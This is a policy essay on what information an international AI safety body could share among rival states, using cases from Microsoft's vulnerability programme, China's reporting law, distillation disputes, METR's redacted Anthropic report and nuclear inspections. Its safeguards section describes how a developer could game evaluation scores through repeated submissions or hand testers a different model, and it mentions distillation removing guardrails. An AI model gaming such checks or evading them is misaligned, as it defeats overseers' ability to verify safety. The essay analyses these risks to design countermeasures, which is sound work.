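Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
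- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

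The G20 is a promising place to bring the two camps together because its 21 members include eight of the Network's ten and five WAICO signatories: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. India and Saudi Arabia, which belong to neither group, also have seats. Kenya and Singapore, the Network's other two members, do not, though the African Union does.

But the G20 has the same weakness as Wassenaar, because its leaders issue joint declarations by consensus. The United States could also be an obstacle, since it opposed the UN panel and tried to keep the ITU out of AI governance. In September, Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early December, Politico was reporting on a "coalition of the willing", according to the Greek news site Enikos. The Enikos article,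 *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the difficulties.

Membership in a coalition of the willing would be open to any state that accepted the guardrails. The coalition could keep stronger wording than a declaration that all 21 members had to approve, but the United States, China or both might stay out. The first guardrail should be the easiest for China to accept, since Xi has also called for AI to remain controllable. Independent checks would be harder while no Chinese institute has clear authority over the country's developers. The fourth guardrail leaves open whether a police force that uses AI to track dissidents counts as a bad actor. Britain's announcement contains no procedure for inspecting signatories or removing those that break their promises.

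## What members of an AI safety body can safely share

Britain's proposed compact would have developers report incidents and let outside experts check their work. If governments set up a body to run such a scheme, its members would have to decide what to tell each other. Even the Network's members, most of them American allies, have not settled this. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that, after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they listed what testers should share and withhold as an open question. Openness about a test makes its result easier to trust, but can also help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

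### Six kinds of information

| Information | Who gains from receiving it | How a recipient could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Institutes with few staff; developers who want comparable results | Apply the same techniques to get more out of its own models |
| Test questions | Other testers, who can repeat the test | Train a model to pass without making it safer; learn from questions about weapons |
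| Results on dangerous capabilities | Governments planning safeguards; developers of similar models | Choose the best model for an attack; measure progress towards a weapon |
| Incident reports | Developers and regulators who could prevent a repeat | Copy the attack; discredit a competitor or another state |
| Security flaws | Anyone who has to defend the affected system | Attack before the manufacturer has fixed the flaw |
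| Access to models | Independent testers | Copy the model's abilities; search it for weaknesses |

The level of detail matters as much as the type of information. Suppose an institute tests whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. It can safely tell other members that biologists graded the answers and that the model had ten attempts at each question. The questions are more sensitive, because they identify the steps at which amateurs usually fail. An attacker could use a full table of results to choose which model to use for each step. A government that only has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards might need to know only that it crossed a danger threshold.

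Incident reports also carry a political risk. In September 2026, the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents logged an American accusation that Chinese companies had copied American models. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) presents the "industrial-scale theft" as fact, although China disputes the charge. The OECD says the entry does not represent its official views. A body with both countries as members would need a neutral way to record disputed incidents.

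### A framework for rivals

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the most systematic attempt to sort safe from unsafe cooperation. It considers the risks that joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

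They then apply these risks to four areas of work and judge two of them easier to share. One is verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Checking a claim that everyone already knows about reveals little new. The other is writing protocols and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident, since these mostly record what all sides already know.

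Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely, though Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals against it. Software or computers built for safety research can usually serve other research too. Evaluators also look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and developers can use what they find. For instance, researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

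The history of standards committees casts doubt on part of this ranking. The NSA's random number generator was a written protocol, and its text contained the back door. Bucknall and colleagues, however, argue that rivals who write protocols together get no chance to do direct harm, because nobody touches an AI system. They accept that states and companies use standards to favour themselves, but consider Chinese misuse an exception. Their paper cites ISO's work on cryptography, which included the NSA's generator, as a precedent for joint standards on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Protocols are a safe subject only if members can demand an explanation of the design, as they did with Simon and Speck.

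The authors all work at Western universities and research groups, and none lists a Chinese affiliation, so the ranking does not show what the Chinese government would consider safe to reveal.

A ranking by subject also leaves out timing and the law that applies to each recipient. Both proved decisive in a programme that has shared dangerous information across borders since 2008.

### Microsoft's early warnings

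When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not yet installed the fix. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws early so they can update their antivirus and network security products in time. Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically receive the details two weeks before the monthly fixes are released, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*.

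In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for operating a computer from elsewhere. Within days, code that exploited the flaw was circulating online. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what it had given its partners under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

The researcher who found the flaw had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys such discoveries and passes them to manufacturers. The initiative quickly denied leaking the code, which left Microsoft as the likely source. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. In May, two months after the code had spread, Microsoft announced in its *MAPP Update* (2012) that it had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the programme for breaking its agreement.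 Microsoft did not accuse the Chinese government or announce any other penalty.

The attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, did more damage. The main events in 2025 were:

- **May:** a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin.
- **24 June to 7 July:** Microsoft notified members of the programme in three rounds, according to an employee of a member company quoted by Reuters.
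- **7 July:** hackers made the earliest attempts that Microsoft later detected.
- **8 July:** Microsoft released its first repairs, which attackers soon found a way around.
- **22 July:** Microsoft, which had by then issued fuller repairs, named the attackers.

Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) names two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group based in China that used the flaws to spread ransomware. The victims included dozens of government agencies and companies, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the American think tank FDD.

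The first attempts came a day before the patches, so the attackers cannot have learned about the flaws by studying the patches. A leak from the programme would explain the timing, but nobody has published proof of one. Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* reports a leak only as a suspicion among some specialists, and Beijing denied any involvement in the attacks. The hackers might have found the flaws themselves or had another source. That August, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain SharePoint.

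Microsoft restricted the programme in July without waiting for proof. A spokesman, David Cuddy, said the limits applied to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, which is a working sample of an attack, as Paganini reported in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). FDD's title therefore overstates the change, because Chinese companies still have some access, though they get less detail.

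The limits may leave ordinary users in China less well protected when a fix comes out, because a security company with only a description of the attack cannot test its product against the real one. A skilled hacker might still work out the attack from the description.

### China's reporting rule and the limits of a promise

Cuddy was referring to a Chinese regulation on security flaws in "network products", which include hardware and software. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued it on 12 July 2021, and it took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Article 7 gives a product's maker two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* still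 describes the two-day deadline as current law.

Article 6 of the regulation only "encourages" organisations and individuals other than a product's maker to report flaws to that maker, according to a summary by HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws. On that reading, a Chinese security firm that heard about a SharePoint flaw from Microsoft did not have to tell the ministry under this regulation, because it was not the maker. Many summaries overstate the duty to report. Lawfare, for example, introduced an interview about the rule by saying it requires researchers to report every flaw within 48 hours.

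The firm would still have had little protection against an official request. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. A court in the firm's home country will not normally punish it for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to obey the law there. The firm's managers may face penalties at home if it refuses the request. If it complies, the foreign partner can expel it or seek damages, but cannot undo the disclosure.

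An AI safety body could put a member in the same position. Suppose a Chinese developer learns at a meeting that a flaw in its coding assistant lets outsiders take over a user's computer. It has promised the other members to keep the flaw secret for 90 days so that everyone with a similar product can fix it. But Chinese law requires it to report the flaw to the government within two days, so it has to break either the promise or the law.

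The rule also restricts what Chinese members could contribute. It forbids giving details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, according to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021). A Chinese institute that found a flaw in an American model could warn the American developer, but probably not the safety body. It is less clear whether the rule covers a trick for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards.

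Governments have good reasons to want reports of flaws, since they defend networks too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. China's rule covers flaws that nobody has used yet, which are the most valuable to a spy agency. According to B2B Cyber Security, experts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that studied what happens to the reports, suspect that the ministry's database is the source of the steady supply of unknown flaws that Chinese hackers exploit.

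American agencies also keep some of the flaws they discover for intelligence use, and American courts can issue secret orders for data that companies hold. A safety body should therefore ask every member which of its country's laws could force it to disclose what it receives. Microsoft's rule similarly depends on a country's reporting law rather than its form of government.

### Copying a model through its answers

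Testers need access to a model, and access can be enough to copy part of it. In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing to see the original's weights. Companies commonly do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to CyberInsider, the agencies alleged that the companies had sent millions of requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence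 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies' advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House also warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails, which makes the dispute about safety as well as commerce.

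China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the charges were groundless and had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies worldwide use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry also offered talks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry also dismissed the advisory, as Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

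The commerce ministry mainly defended the practice and did not specifically deny that the six companies had used American models in this way. Its point about double standards has some merit, since distillation is not itself illegal. But the Chinese models it mentioned are open for anyone to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

A safety body could reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests. A tester who asks 5,000 questions ten times each needs 50,000 answers, far fewer than the millions in the American allegations. A tester could still collect a smaller set of especially useful answers, such as those from a version of the model without safeguards.

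Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could build a joint computing cluster for safety research, but this would raise a related problem. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to preserve its lead in AI. If China took part, its researchers could remotely use chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy, so Washington would be unlikely to agree. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai expect the distillation dispute to lead to more export controls, aimed more directly at models and algorithms. The American exemption for standards work might not help, because it covers exchanges intended to lead to a published standard, and a safety body would want to keep some of its tests secret.

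### Withholding evidence from friends

Developers also keep secrets from allied governments and the public in their own country. In 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

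METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", many of which are American.

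A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Anthropic withheld this evidence from the British parliament even though Britain's AI Security Institute works with the company on the safety of its models.

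Withheld details can change what readers conclude. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

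Developers do not always remove so much. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR explained that each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about the speed and methods of research is probably more useful to a competitor than evidence that an agent misbehaved.

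The terms METR agreed with Anthropic would suit an international body. Anthropic could remove facts, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed facts. Readers still cannot check the conclusion, but they know how much of it they must take on trust.

### How nuclear inspectors keep secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members include Russia, China and Iran, has handled the secrets of rival states for decades. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard inspection agreement, from the early 1970s, requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and not to pass what it learns to other states. The agency may give its governing board specific findings, but only as far as the board needs them to do its job.

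A 1997 model agreement added "managed access", which lets a plant operator cover a machine or switch off a screen before inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors can still make their check. States can also reject individual inspectors. This protects them against spies but lets them obstruct inspections, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

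The IAEA sends its confidential reports on Iran to the 35 governments on its board, and journalists often obtain them within hours. The fear that inspectors might spy has some basis. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence agents had worked under cover in a UN commission disarming Iraq. The commission was separate from the IAEA, but any government asked to admit inspectors can cite the case.

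An AI safety body could copy the IAEA's legal structure. The agency's inspectors work for the agency and have immunity for their official acts, so a national court cannot simply order them to hand over their notes. People in the Network work for national institutes, and the Network has no treaty to protect them from their own governments' demands. A treaty body with its own staff would protect them better, though a government could still privately pressure its citizens who work there.

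The IAEA's method of measurement is harder to copy for AI. An inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to build a bomb. But to check whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon, a tester has to know what a correct answer looks like, so the test itself contains dangerous information. The agency's database of lost and stolen nuclear material is a closer precedent for sharing incident reports. Governments report cases in confidence, and the agency publishes mainly totals and trends.

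### What safeguards can and cannot do

Microsoft's restricted programme is an example of **tiered access**, in which members receive different amounts of detail. Security agencies also use labels to show how far a recipient may share something. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) marks the distillation advisory "TLP:CLEAR", so anyone may share it. The system's strictest label, red, limits information to the people who receive it directly. An AI safety body could publish its methods, give results to all members and tell only the affected developers about an unrepaired flaw. But a label does not physically stop anyone from forwarding a document, and neither did the agreement that DPTech had signed.

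A body can also **share results without the test questions**. The developer's model and the institute's questions run together on a sealed system, and only the score comes out. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that such a system can keep test data private. Outsiders then have to trust that the questions were good. A developer can also exploit the score by trying repeatedly. Suppose a model must refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests to pass, and its true refusal rate is only 90%:

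1. On a single attempt, it has about a 6% chance of passing by luck.
2. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions that are all equally unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.94^10, or about 45%.

The institute therefore has to limit the number of attempts and count the failures. Even then, a state that wanted a dangerous model could use a high score as a sign of progress.

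**Vetting contractors** matters because institutes hire outside companies to write specialised questions and run tests. Universities that work with foreign partners already check sanctions lists and military links. A safety body could also ask who owns a contractor and who its other customers are, which might have raised questions about RSA's contract with the NSA. Checks work less well against individuals. Edward Snowden had passed the American government's vetting before he copied the NSA's files. Even an honest contractor that passes vetting may be legally required to obey an order from its government.

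The most ambitious safeguard is **verification that reveals only a pass or fail**. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from nuclear weapons without exposing the weapons' design. A detector in a closed case measured the radiation, a computer compared it with agreed limits, and the inspector saw only a green or red light. The three partners built prototypes but never put the system into use.

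Cryptographers can now do something similar for AI. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve:

1. The developer publishes a "commitment", a short code calculated from the model's weights. It cannot later pass off a different model as the one behind that code.
2. A tester sends a question, and the developer returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it.
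3. The tester's computer checks the proof without learning the weights.

This would stop a developer from giving testers a safer model than the one it had agreed to submit. However, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing an answer with a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing. A tester could therefore ask for proofs of only a random sample, chosen after the developer had returned all the answers. If 5% of the answers came from a different model, 20 checks would miss all of them about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and 100 checks would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

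A valid proof does not show that the model is safe or that the developer has no other, more dangerous model. The checking software could also contain a back door. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in the open and paying people to find faults. That would help, although the NSA's generator stayed in use for years after public criticism.

### The price of withholding

A body that shared nothing sensitive would avoid most of these dangers, but its members would repeat each other's work and could not check each other's findings. They would also leave the rest of the world less safe. If American testers found an easy way to make models give instructions for a nerve agent and told only American companies, Chinese developers might release open models with the same weakness. Anyone could download them, including people in the United States, and nobody could recall the copies.

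Members' political aims can make this worse. The American institute takes part in the Network partly to serve the AI Action Plan's aim of countering authoritarian influence, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A government with that aim may withhold a warning that would also protect its own citizens.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safeguards would meet the same two conditions. One example is a method for stopping a model from copying itself to other computers, if the developer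 could explain it without revealing how it trained the model.
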